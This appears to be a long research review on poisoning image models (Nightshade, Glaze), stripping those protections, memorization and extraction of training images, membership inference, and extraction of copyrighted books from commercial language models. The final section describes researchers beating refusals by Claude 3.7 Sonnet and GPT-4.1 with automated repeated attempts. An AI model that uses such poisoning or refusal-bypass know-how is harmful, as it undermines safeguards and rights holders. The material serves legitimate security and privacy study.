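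The same group had already built Glaze, which protects an artist's individual style. People who want to copy a style often fine-tune an image model on a small set of the artist's pictures. *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024) explains that Glaze interferes by choosing a very different style, making a version of the picture in that style, and searching for a nearly invisible change that moves the original towards that version in the model's internal representation. The copyist's model then learns the wrong style. Glaze only hides a style, whereas Nightshade damages models trained on the pictures.

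Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) proposed Nightshade for owners whose pictures end up in training sets because web scrapers ignore opt-out requests. In 2025, legal analysts cited by the University of Cambridge noted that copyright offers little help against imitation because it protects particular works and not a style. The university put the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million.

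### A few hundred images among 600 million

Image models had seemed safe from poisoning because traditional attacks needed to poison nearly 20% of the training set, or nearly 120 million images in a dataset of 600 million captioned images. Shan and colleagues instead counted the images for each concept in a web dataset of that size and found that 92% of concepts had fewer than 240,000 images each, or 0.04% of the total.

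The Nightshade researchers also varied the amount of clean data about a concept, and found that a successful attack needed altered images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to it. That would be 4,800 altered images (0.0008% of the dataset) for a concept with 240,000 clean images, and 200 (0.00003%) for one with 10,000. These figures are extrapolations, because the experiments used much smaller datasets.

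The number of altered images needed therefore grows with the amount of clean data, probably because every clean picture of a dog reinforces the correct meaning of the word. By contrast, the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor in language models was nearly constant.

Nightshade therefore helps some owners much more than others. An illustrator who posts a hundred dog pictures falls far short of the 4,800 needed, so many other illustrators might have to alter theirs too. But the dataset may contain only a few thousand pictures linked to an artist's name or a studio's cartoon character, and the owner may have published most of them.

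### A cat's latent under a dog's caption

The simplest way to teach a model the wrong picture is to give photographs of cats the caption "dog". Researchers call this a dirty-label attack. It is easy to notice, and it requires control over the captions. Nightshade is a clean-label attack, which means that the caption correctly describes what a person would recognise in the picture. It starts with a dog picture x and a typical cat picture x_a, and looks for a small change δ that minimises

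D(F(x + δ), F(x_a))

The network F extracts features from an image, D is the distance between two sets of features, and a limit on δ keeps the change hard to notice. The cat pictures come from an image generator, which makes them typical, so the altered images all push the model in roughly the same direction.

In latent diffusion, the denoiser trains on the caption "a dog" paired with the latent of the altered dog picture, which is now close to the latent of a cat. It can lower its loss only by recovering cat-like shapes whenever the prompt contains "dog", much as it would if someone had labelled a real cat picture "a dog".

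Small changes to the pixels can move the latent far if their effects add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one entry of the latent is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel value changes by 0.02 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically shifts by 0.02 · 0.01 · √10,000 = 0.02. If changes of the same size each have the same sign as their pixel's weight, the sum shifts by 0.02 · 0.01 · 10,000 = 2, a hundred times as much. A real encoder is more complicated than a weighted sum, but a program with access to it can search for changes that add up in the same way.

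The denoiser is much less sensitive than the encoder. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) reports an experiment that altered latents directly and allowed changes nearly ten times larger than the limit for pixels. The denoiser's noise estimates remained reasonable, possibly because its input always contains random noise. *CAT* (2025), which covers nine protective settings including Glaze, also finds that they work mainly because they distort the latent.

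Developers can reduce this sensitivity by training the encoder for robustness. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes such an encoder, which withstood both Glaze and Mist, a similar protection tool. Many image models share one encoder, so replacing it with a more robust one could weaken the protection of many pictures at once.

### What the poisoned models drew

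In Shan and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can add altered images and their captions to the training data but has no access to the training process. The researchers trained one latent diffusion model from scratch. They further trained three pretrained models (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd) on 100,000 images, although the paper's appendix gives the number as 50,000. DeepFloyd denoises pixels instead of latents, so a misled latent encoder cannot fully explain its vulnerability to the attack.

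The researchers measured the attack's success by prompting each poisoned model for the target concept 1,000 times. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, assigned each generated image to one of 121 concepts, and the attack counted as successful when CLIP chose a concept other than the target. With clean models, this happened less than 8% of the time. The researchers also asked 185 people to rate how well the images matched the prompt.

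With 50 altered images, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time as measured by CLIP, and with 200 it succeeded more than 84% of the time. When the researchers computed the changes using one model and trained a different model on the altered images, the success rate with 200 images stayed above 70%. Artists need the attack to work across models because they may not know which model will be trained on their pictures.

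These numbers are better evidence about updates to an existing model than about a complete pretraining run. Two hundred pictures are 0.2% of a 100,000-image update, about 6,000 times their share of a 600-million-image dataset, and such a small update contains few clean pictures of any one concept. The CLIP measure is also lenient towards the attack, because it counts a picture of any wrong object as a success, not just the one the attacker chose.

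The damage spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" also spoiled "puppy" and "wolf". With 100 altered images in SDXL's training data, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on the poisoned concept, 76% on its closest neighbours and 5% on distant concepts. The text encoder gives related words similar vectors, so a user cannot avoid the damage by choosing a synonym. Poisoning hundreds of unrelated concepts at once made the model worse at everything.

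*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) independently found that poisoning spreads to similar concepts. The paper considers an attacker who wants harmless prompts to produce unsafe images, and the spread hinders this attacker because it makes the manipulation easier to discover. For artists who want to discourage scraping, the spread is useful because poisoning one concept also damages several others in the developer's model.

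### Detection and removal

Anyone can download Nightshade, so people who want to defeat it can generate altered images to study. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used images they had altered themselves to train a system that recognises and removes the changes. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged no clean ones. At that rate, about one of the 4,800 altered pictures in the earlier example would escape detection.

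The changes are easy to learn because they follow a pattern. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes them as more regular than the images they are added to, and infers from LightShed's success that existing tools use only a narrow range of the possible changes.

The makers of a protection tool can respond to removal methods with a new version. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the Glaze team released version 2.1 after earlier removal methods appeared, and claimed it was more resistant. But a new version doesn't strengthen the protection on pictures already online, and a scraper can keep copies until a better removal tool exists.

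Removing the protection may not require a specialised tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need …*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary image-to-image models in eight case studies covering six kinds of protection. The models removed the protective changes and outperformed the specialised methods they were compared with. In a user study of pictures protected with Mist, they also did significantly better than LightShed. More capable models removed more of the protection, and if that pattern holds, every improvement in image models weakens the protection of pictures that artists have already published. The researchers also tried to design changes that their own method could not remove, and failed.

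The effect on an artist depends on what a developer does with the pictures it detects. If the developer discards them, Nightshade has worked as an opt-out that the scraper could not ignore. If the developer cleans them and trains on them, as LightShed makes possible, the artist has gained nothing. According to TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025), the tools offer "only a false sense of protection". That seems right for an artist who relies on Nightshade alone against a determined developer. The LightShed team shares its code only with researchers, and one member, Phillip Rieger, told Fast Company Middle East that the team did not intend the work as an attack on the tools or on artists.

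### Newer models and machine-written captions

Developers have changed how they label training images since the Nightshade experiments. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13 image models in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. Since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023, every model with documented captioning has used captions written by a vision-language model, which describes images in text. This defeats the simple dirty-label attack, because the captioner labels a picture of a cat as a cat, but it does not stop Nightshade, whose altered pictures of dogs still get captions about dogs.

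Wu and colleagues, who include several of Nightshade's creators, expect clean-label images made for one model to have little effect on others, but their study did not test this. Their expectation is hard to reconcile with the transfer rates above 70% in the original Nightshade paper, although the models in that paper were all from an earlier generation.

A different attack makes small changes to a picture so that the captioner describes the wrong object. One test fine-tuned FLUX, whose denoiser is a transformer, on 12,500 image-caption pairs, including 125 altered pictures for each of 25 concepts. Poisoning succeeded 99% of the time on FLUX, compared with 94% on SDXL and 95% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which both use a U-Net. Unaltered pictures with deliberately wrong captions succeeded 100% of the time on FLUX.

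A transformer denoiser therefore learns false links between words and pictures at least as readily as a U-Net. All these models learn from captioned pairs with a denoising objective, so the choice of denoiser probably does not cause the vulnerability. However, a quarter of the pairs (3,125 of 12,500) were poisoned, which is a very high dose. With 25 altered pictures per concept instead of 125, the attack's success rate on Stable Diffusion 2.1 fell to 58%.

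Two simple defences worked only when the attacker hadn't planned for them. Compressing pictures before captioning prevented every wrong caption. Filtering out pairs whose picture and caption disagreed removed all the poison, along with 5% of the clean data. When the attacker knew about both defences, 89% of the altered pictures got the wrong caption despite compression, and the filter caught only 6% of the poison.

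Evidence about the encoders of newer models comes from work on image editing, where protective changes to a photograph are meant to stop a model from altering it and no training takes place. *VOID* (2026) reports that such changes spoiled edits by FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein, mostly through wrong colours and distorted content. In *VETO* (2026), protection against FLUX.2 remained effective on 300 test cases after common image processing. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) tested older methods, however, and found that their changes sometimes made an edit follow the prompt more closely.

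Newer models still learn from wrong captions, and small changes to an image can still disrupt them. Nightshade works only if both weaknesses are present during training and the model is affected by changes that an artist computed for a different model. None of these studies trained a transformer-based image model on Nightshade's own images, so its effect on current models is still unknown.

### An attack on models or a defence of owners

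Shan and colleagues call their method a poisoning attack and recommend it as a defence for owners whose pictures are used without consent. An altered picture does not harm viewers, and it affects a model only if somebody trains on it. Scrapers can ignore opt-out requests without penalty, and artists usually have no way to check whether they did. If unlicensed pictures may be poisoned, developers have a reason to pay for licensed ones.

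One objection to Nightshade is that the technique is the same whoever uses it. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) lists it among clean-label attacks, alongside methods with no protective purpose. Nightshade can also harm people who did not take artists' work. A teacher who asks a poisoned model for a dog gets a cat, and a researcher who respects opt-outs may still collect an altered picture that someone else reposted without the opt-out notice.

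Attackers can exploit similar weaknesses to do harm. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, the study of expired web domains, tested this on a model that matches images with text. Replacing 1,000 images, just 0.00025% of the training data, changed how the model classified a chosen picture in 60% of cases, even though the attacker did not control the captions.

I find the owners' case convincing for an artist who alters pictures of their own characters or in their own style, because the damage then falls mostly on imitations of that work. It is weaker for a campaign to corrupt what models generate for the word "dog", which nobody owns. Detection also shifts the damage toward smaller developers. A large company can afford to screen its whole dataset, while a small research project may train on whatever it downloads, so the developers artists most want to deter are probably best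 able to protect themselves.

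## Training images reproduced by Stable Diffusion

An image model can sometimes reproduce one of its training images almost unchanged. Such a copy raises a clearer legal question than an imitated style does, and it can expose any private photographs in the training data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) recovered about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion, and most later work on the subject builds on its method.

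### About a hundred copies among 175 million pictures

The researchers attacked version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, which has 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million images. They assumed an attacker who can submit any prompt and knows the captions of some training images, but cannot see the weights or choose the random noise from which generation starts.

The researchers began with images that appear many times in the training data, because trying every caption would have taken too much computation. They used CLIP to turn each image into a list of 512 numbers, and treated two images as near-duplicates if their lists were very similar. They then generated 500 images from each of the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images, 175 million in total.

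Different starting noise normally produces different pictures, so the researchers could look for likely copies without consulting the training set. They generated 500 pictures for each caption and flagged any group of at least 10 that were nearly identical to one another. Plain grey backgrounds made some unrelated pictures look alike, so they cut each picture into 16 tiles and compared pictures by the largest difference between matching tiles.

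Finally, they compared the flagged pictures with the training images. Their distance between pictures a and b, each with d pixel values between 0 and 1, is

ℓ(a, b) = √(Σ(a_i − b_i)²/d)

Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG file moves it by about 0.02. The researchers counted a distance of up to 0.15 as a copy, and 94 images met this standard. They also looked through the top 1,000 candidates by eye and found 13 more near-copies. (The paper gives the total as 109, although its own figures add up to 107.)

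This definition is narrow. Given a prompt for a photograph of Barack Obama, the model generated a clearly recognisable one, but it did not count because it was more than 0.3 away from every training image. That would not reassure someone who objects to appearing in generated images at all.

Even under these favourable conditions, only about 0.03% of the captions tried produced copies. But the attacker can identify the copies by ranking groups of pictures by how closely the pictures in each group agree. The first 50 results in this ranking were all copies. A recognisable person was the main subject in 58% of the copied images, and 35% carried an explicit notice restricting their use.

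Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, though 100 images are only about a millionth of that set. This finding somewhat overstates the importance of repetition, because the researchers had searched only among duplicated images. They also tried the 10,000 images that differed most from their neighbours in the dataset, and Stable Diffusion copied none of them. Imagen, a 2-billion-parameter model that Google had not released, copied 3 of its 500 most unusual training images, each of which occurred only once in its training data. Repetition therefore makes copying much more likely but isn't necessary for it.

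Imagen also reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images, or 2.3%. Nasr and colleagues call this significantly higher than the rate for Stable Diffusion, but the comparison is uneven because the 350,000 captions used for Stable Diffusion extend much further down its list of most duplicated images. The test on unusual images is better evidence that Imagen memorized more.

In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) achieved a similar extraction with several orders of magnitude fewer calls to the network. He also described "template" copies, which keep most of a training image but change parts of it. A detector has to find the original and mask out the changed parts before it can recognise such a copy. Webster also extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4.

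### What a perfect denoiser would do

The denoising loss rewards copying, as can be seen by deriving the denoiser that minimises it. Suppose the training images are x_1 to x_n. The software picks one at random and adds Gaussian noise of strength σ to give the noisy image x. (Dividing the noisy image in the earlier mixing formula by √ᾱ_t gives this form, with σ = √((1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t).) An estimate of the noise gives an estimate m of the original image, so it is enough to find the best m.

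Any of the n images could have produced x, but a nearby one is a more plausible source than a distant one. Under Gaussian noise the plausibility of x_i is proportional to s_i = exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2σ²), and the expected squared error at x is proportional to

Σ s_i·‖m − x_i‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives Σ s_i·(m − x_i) = 0, and therefore

m(x) = Σ w_i·x_i, with w_i = s_i / Σ s_j

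The best possible denoiser returns a weighted average of the training images. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) proves the equivalent formula for the noise estimate and notes that the weights are a softmax over negative squared distances, much like attention over the training set. It also proves that all the weight moves to the nearest image as the noise level σ approaches zero. If two images lie at distances a < b from the noisy input x, the ratio of the nearer image's weight to the farther one's is exp((b² − a²)/2σ²), which grows without limit as σ shrinks.

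The smallest interesting case has two training "images", each a single number, −1 and +1. Multiplying out the squares leaves weights proportional to e^(−x/σ²) and e^(x/σ²), so the best estimate is

m(x) = (e^(x/σ²) − e^(−x/σ²)) / (e^(x/σ²) + e^(−x/σ²)) = tanh(x/σ²)

At x = 0.5 and σ = 1 this is 0.46, which lies between the two training points. At the same x with σ = 0.3 it is 0.99997, almost exactly the training point +1. With the noise settings of Ho and colleagues, generation starts at step 1,000 and counts down, reaching σ = 1 at about step 260 and σ = 0.3 at about step 90. A perfect denoiser would therefore start with a blurred average of the training images and end on one of them, whatever the starting noise.

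Duplicates also change the estimate, because the formula's sum has one term for each copy of an image. If +1 occurs 100 times in the data and −1 once, the estimate at x = 0 and σ = 1 is 99/101, or about 0.98, instead of 0, so nearly every run ends at the repeated image.

Results from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image model, support the idea that the training objective affects how many training images a model reproduces. A GAN's generator learns from a second network trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and it never receives a training image as input. Nasr and colleagues generated about a million pictures with each of several published models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Two diffusion models reproduced 301 and 232 training images. The GAN with the best image quality, which equaled that of the first diffusion model, reproduced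 150.

However, the GANs also reproduced training images, so the denoising loss is not the only cause. The training data also matter, and not only because of duplicates. Among models trained for the study, diffusion models reproduced 1,280 images and a GAN reproduced 361. Both sets included the same 244 images, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

### Why most generated pictures are new

A perfect denoiser would reproduce its training set, yet Stable Diffusion rarely does. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) attribute this difference to the order in which a network learns. They trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 face photographs, reduced to 32×32 greyscale. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the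 second nearest.

With a network of 4 million parameters, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many photographs were in the dataset. Copying began after about 300 steps per photograph, which is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 photographs and almost 10 million for 32,768. Between the point where quality levels off and the point where copying begins, the model makes good pictures that are not copies, and this period gets longer as the dataset grows. By these figures, a model trained on about 330 photographs would start copying as soon as its pictures became good.

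Models trained on larger datasets began copying later, even when they had been trained on each picture equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues ensured this by using the entire dataset for every update, and so ruled out the explanation that copying starts later because each picture is used less often in a larger dataset.

They attribute this to the shape of the function that the network has to learn. In the two-point example, the slope of tanh(x/σ²) at zero is 1/σ², which is 1 at σ = 1 and about 11 at σ = 0.3. At low noise, the perfect denoiser's output jumps from one training image to the next, and a large dataset requires many such jumps. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. The network therefore spends a long time learning a smooth approximation, which is close to the right denoiser for faces in general, and learns the jumps specific to its training set only much later.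 The same two stages appeared in a simplified network that they could solve mathematically.

Doubling the network's width halved the training time it needed to produce good images and the time before it began copying training images. If the dataset is large enough for the network, copying never starts, because the network cannot represent all the jumps that copying requires.

These networks had between 1 and 16 million parameters, far fewer than Stable Diffusion's 890 million. Most of the experiments also used plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train diffusion models with an optimizer called Adam, which reached both stages in many fewer steps on artificial data. The step counts therefore can't be used to predict when a commercial model would begin to copy its training images. The study also did not vary the number of duplicates. A model probably starts copying a picture with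 hundreds of duplicates long before it starts copying the rest of the dataset, which would fit the results from Stable Diffusion.

### From a caption to a copy

Stable Diffusion often returns the same copy whatever noise it starts from, so the caption must determine the result early. After the first denoising step, one can estimate the finished latent by assuming that the current noise estimate is exactly right. In *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) prove that if the model's loss on a training caption and its image is low enough, this first estimate is close to the latent of the training image with high probability. Without the prompt, the estimate is close to the average of all training latents, because pure noise contains no information about any particular image.

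Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference. If x* is the latent of the training image, μ the average latent and g the guidance scale, the combined estimate is approximately

μ + g·(x* − μ)

Suppose one entry of the latent is 0.1 on average and 0.5 in the training image. With g = 7, the first guided estimate is 0.1 + 7·0.4 = 2.9, far above the target of 0.5. This estimate affects the next latent, which the denoiser receives both with and without the prompt, so even the estimate made without the prompt begins to depend on the prompt.

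The finished picture can be a copy only if the overshoot disappears. At the last step, the error in the result equals the error in the estimate with the prompt, plus g − 1 times the difference between the estimates with and without the prompt. With g = 7, any remaining difference is multiplied by six. Both estimates therefore have to match the training image. Kim and colleagues show that agreement between them does not prove copying, since they could agree on something else. The proofs assume that both estimates are the best possible, which a real network only approximates.

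The text encoder seems to contribute to memorization. Stable Diffusion 1.4 gives its denoiser 77 text vectors for every prompt and fills unused positions by repeating the end-of-text marker. During the encoder's training, only that marker's vector had to represent the whole sentence. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, found that every previously reported memorized prompt has fewer than 40 tokens. For each of these prompts, the denoiser therefore receives more than 30 near-copies of the same summary.

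The researchers tested this on 458 prompts that reliably produce a copy. They measured similarity with SSCD, a score from a network that detects copied images, and took scores around 0.5 to mean that two pictures look almost the same. When they blanked out the vectors of the words, the new pictures still scored 0.42 against the original output. When they kept the words and blanked out the end marker and the padding, similarity fell to 0.04 and the pictures were no longer coherent. The end marker already contained the information from the words, and the padding multiplied its influence.

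Kim and No add that Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose encoder no longer pads with the end marker, produces far fewer exact copies. But the developers had already removed duplicates from the training data for version 2.0, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the padding change from the effect of cleaner data.

The padding also explains exact copies better than template copies. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) measured how much cross-attention each token received. For exact copies in version 1.4, the end marker received much more attention than for ordinary prompts. For template copies in version 2.0, it received less than for ordinary prompts in the early steps and about the same later, while other tokens stood out, and these varied by prompt.

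Researchers disagree about whether a few neurons store a memorized picture. *Finding NeMo* (2024), cited by Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, located neurons associated with memorization in the cross-attention layers. *Finding DORI* disputes that memorization is so local. If a few neurons were responsible, a developer could switch them off before publishing the weights, but the model could still reproduce the picture if many other parts of the network can produce the same copy.

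### Testing whether a picture was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a given picture was in the training data, even if the model does not reproduce it. An artist could use it to support a complaint, and an auditor could use it to check whether a developer has honoured a deletion request. The test can also harm people. If a model was trained on scans of patients with a certain disease, showing that someone's scan was among them reveals that person's diagnosis.

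The simplest test of whether a picture was in the training data adds noise to it and measures how well the model removes the noise, since the loss is usually lower on training images. Nasr and colleagues found that moderate noise works best, roughly steps 50 to 300 of 1,000, because less noise is easy to remove from any picture and more is too hard. They also trained 16 comparison models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, to estimate the loss for a picture with and without training on it. Using these estimates, they identified 71% of training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

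In experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues, the loss on training images fell below the loss on new images some time before the first copies appeared. This gap can be used to tell that a model trained on a picture even if the model never reproduces it.

Do and Alabi used the formula for the perfect denoiser to design a test that needs less computation. Earlier tests mostly checked whether the model's reconstruction is close to the original image, which can mislead. In the two-point example, the number 0 is not in the training set, but both weights are one half, so its reconstruction is exactly 0 and looks perfect. The variance around that reconstruction is 1, whereas for a training point at low noise it is almost zero. Do and Alabi therefore estimate both the reconstruction's error and the spread of the training images averaged to produce it, by slightly changing the input and measuring how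 the noise estimate responds.

On CIFAR-10, this method identified 50.8% of training images at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 16.1% for the best earlier method using the same amount of computation. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, it identified 14.3% with two calls to the network, while the earlier method identified 9.3% with many more calls.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, most of the pictures the test flags can be false alarms if few of those checked were in the training data. Suppose an artist checks 1,000 pictures, of which 10 were in the training data. At the rates for CIFAR-10, the test correctly flags about 5 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 990, so about two-thirds of the flagged pictures are false alarms.

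Do and Alabi's attack requires submitting a noisy image and reading the model's noise estimate. This is easy with downloaded weights, but public services usually return only finished pictures. *Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such services that relies on a flaw in the usual noise settings. At the noisiest training step of Stable Diffusion, the image still has a weight of 0.068, so the model learns to treat even apparently pure noise as containing a faint trace of the picture.

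To test whether a picture was in the training data, the attacker runs a public model's denoising process backwards, which turns the picture into noise that keeps a trace of it. The target model then generates a new picture from that noise and the original caption. If the new picture closely resembles the original, the original was probably in the training data. The attacker needs to see only the finished picture, but the service must accept noise supplied by the user, and many services do not.

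Lian and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four small datasets. When the dataset was 2,500 captioned photographs from MS-COCO, the test ranked a random training image above a random new one 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It identified 21.8% of training images while wrongly flagging 1% of new ones. When the attacker had to use machine-written captions instead of the real ones, these rates fell to 64% and 5.6%. A defence that adjusts training whenever the model appears to be memorizing reduced the share of training images identified only from 21.8% to 17.9%.

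Fine-tuning is common, and it favours the attacker because the datasets are small and the model is trained on each picture many times. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that people upload fine-tuned models with the name of the original model, and sometimes with the training captions, so an attacker can download both versions and compare them. None of these tests shows that an outsider could reliably identify one picture among the hundreds of millions used in pretraining.

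### Cleaner data and changes at generation time

Developers can remove duplicates before training. Nasr and colleagues deleted 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and trained again. The number of training images copied among about a million generated pictures fell by 23%, from 1,280 to 986. The team expected a larger effect in models such as Stable Diffusion, where copying depended more strongly on repetition. Later models support this for exact copies, which Zhao and colleagues describe as much rarer after duplicates are removed, but Webster showed that template copies remain.

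The researchers counted copies on CIFAR-10 by comparing the generated pictures directly with the training set, so the count measures how much the model had memorized rather than what an outsider could obtain. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods generally needed aids such as known captions or access to the training data.

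Differential privacy formally guarantees that the trained model depends very little on any single image. It does this by limiting how much each image can change the weights and adding noise to each update. Do and Alabi found that it still works against their test. But when Nasr and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, training failed every time, even with very weak privacy settings.

An operator can change how a finished model generates pictures. Zhao and colleagues compared several such methods on prompts that produce strong copies. They tuned each method for the lowest similarity to the training image, within a limit on how far the match to the prompt could fall. The table gives the SSCD similarity to the training image (lower is better) and, for exact copies, a CLIP score for how well the picture matches the prompt (higher is better).

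| Change at generation time | Exact copies, v1.4: similarity | Exact copies, v1.4: prompt match | Template copies, v1.4: similarity | Template copies, v2.0: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.346 | 0.776 | 0.735 |
| Add random tokens to the prompt | 0.328 | 0.263 | 0.617 | 0.543 |
| Adjust the prompt's vectors to weaken its pull | 0.115 | 0.267 | 0.545 | 0.260 |
| Block attention to the end marker and padding | 0.113 | 0.258 | 0.602 | 0.356 |
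| Choose different starting noise | 0.191 | 0.256 | 0.479 | 0.401 |
| GUARD (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.079 | 0.266 | 0.517 | 0.193 |

GUARD looks for tokens with unusually high cross-attention at each step and reduces their influence. It then steers generation towards the resulting noise estimate and away from the one from the unaltered prompt. This takes three noise estimates per step instead of two, although the software can compute them together.

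All the methods stop most exact copies, but they also make pictures follow the prompt less closely. With GUARD, the prompt match falls by 23%, from 0.346 to 0.266. This probably exaggerates the loss, because a copied picture fits its own caption unusually well. Ordinary prompts on the same model score about 0.299, and GUARD's score is 11% below that. Template copies are harder to prevent, and in Stable Diffusion 1.4 no method brought their similarity below 0.479.

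Joo and colleagues lessen this drawback by strengthening the words of the prompt instead of weakening them. Their method first spreads attention over neighbouring tokens, then doubles the weight of the words and cuts the weight of the padding to a tenth. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, one setting produced images as similar to the training images as those from a setting of the starting-noise method (both 0.2265), but they matched the prompt better (0.273 against 0.265). The method needs no additional noise estimates. The same settings also reduced template copies in DeepFloyd, which has a different text encoder.

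Most of these measurements come from the U-Net versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.4 and 2.0. Zhao and colleagues also tested the transformer-based version 3.0, where GUARD again did better than the other methods that could run on it. They believe they are the first to test any such defence on that model, so evidence for transformer-based image models is still limited.

Defences that act during image generation leave memorized images in the model's weights. A hosted service can apply these defences to every request, but anyone who downloads the model can omit them. Openly published models therefore have to be protected through their training data or training process.

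## Books recovered from language models

Language models can reproduce their training text, including a few famous books almost in full, much as image models reproduce training pictures. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered two in-copyright novels, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*, nearly whole from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

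### Fourteen books and four commercial systems

The attacker in this study is a paying customer who can send prompts and read replies but cannot see the model's weights or probabilities. In August and September 2025, the researchers tried to recover fourteen books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. Eleven of the books were in copyright in the United States and two were in the public domain. The last, a control, was a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it. Most of the other thirteen were books that an open model was already known to have memorized, so the results probably overstate how much of an average book an attacker could recover.

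For each book, the researchers gave the model a sentence or two from the opening and asked it to continue. If the reply matched the book closely enough, they kept asking for more without supplying more of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a published technique that automates repeated attempts to get past refusals. For *Harry Potter*, this took 258 attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 on GPT-4.1.

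A reply of tens of thousands of words will rarely match a book exactly, so the researchers measured near-verbatim recall. Their software finds runs of words that the book and the output share in the same order, and joins runs with only a few differing words between them. It then discards any joined run with fewer than 100 matching words, and divides the number of remaining matching words by the length of the book. Two runs of 60 and 50 words with three changed words between them count as 110 words, while an isolated run of 90 words is discarded. The measure misses passages that the model outputs in the wrong order, but it is very unlikely to count a chance resemblance.

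These are the results for *Harry Potter*:

| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the continuation requests | Refused at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984* and of the two public-domain books, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other runs recovered less than 10% of the book. Extraction of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, failed at the opening on all four systems, as did the control. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced is still about 3,700 words.

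Ahmed and colleagues warn repeatedly against reading such figures as a ranking. They adjusted the settings for each system to extract as much text as possible, used the technique for getting past refusals on only two of them, and mostly report a single run per book. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue after the first chapter, so its score is not evidence of what its weights contain. The researchers recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. The low score therefore at least partly reflects the system's safeguards and how hard the researchers tried.

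The researchers notified the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. When the 90 days ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### The probability of a passage

With an open model, researchers can calculate how likely a passage is instead of sampling and hoping. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, took 100 tokens of a book at a time, used the first 50 as the prompt, and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is a product:

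p = p₁ · p₂ · … · p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token given the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second correct token given the prompt and the first token, and so on. A single pass through the model gives all 50 probabilities.

Small differences in the probability of each token greatly change the chance of extracting a whole passage. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the model produces the passage with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, which is roughly three attempts in five. At 0.90 per token, the probability is 0.90⁵⁰, or about 0.005. An attacker with 100 attempts still has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰, or about 40%, of extracting the exact passage at least once. For a passage twice as long, also at 0.90 per token, the probability per attempt falls to about 0.00003, which is one reason Ahmed and colleagues asked for their books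 in short instalments.

In the study of open models, a passage counted as extractable if the model's probability of generating it was at least 0.001, or about 87% per token on average. To check that a model could not reach this level just by guessing well, the researchers calculated the same probabilities for books published after the models' training. In one 2025 novel, no passage reached even 10⁻¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

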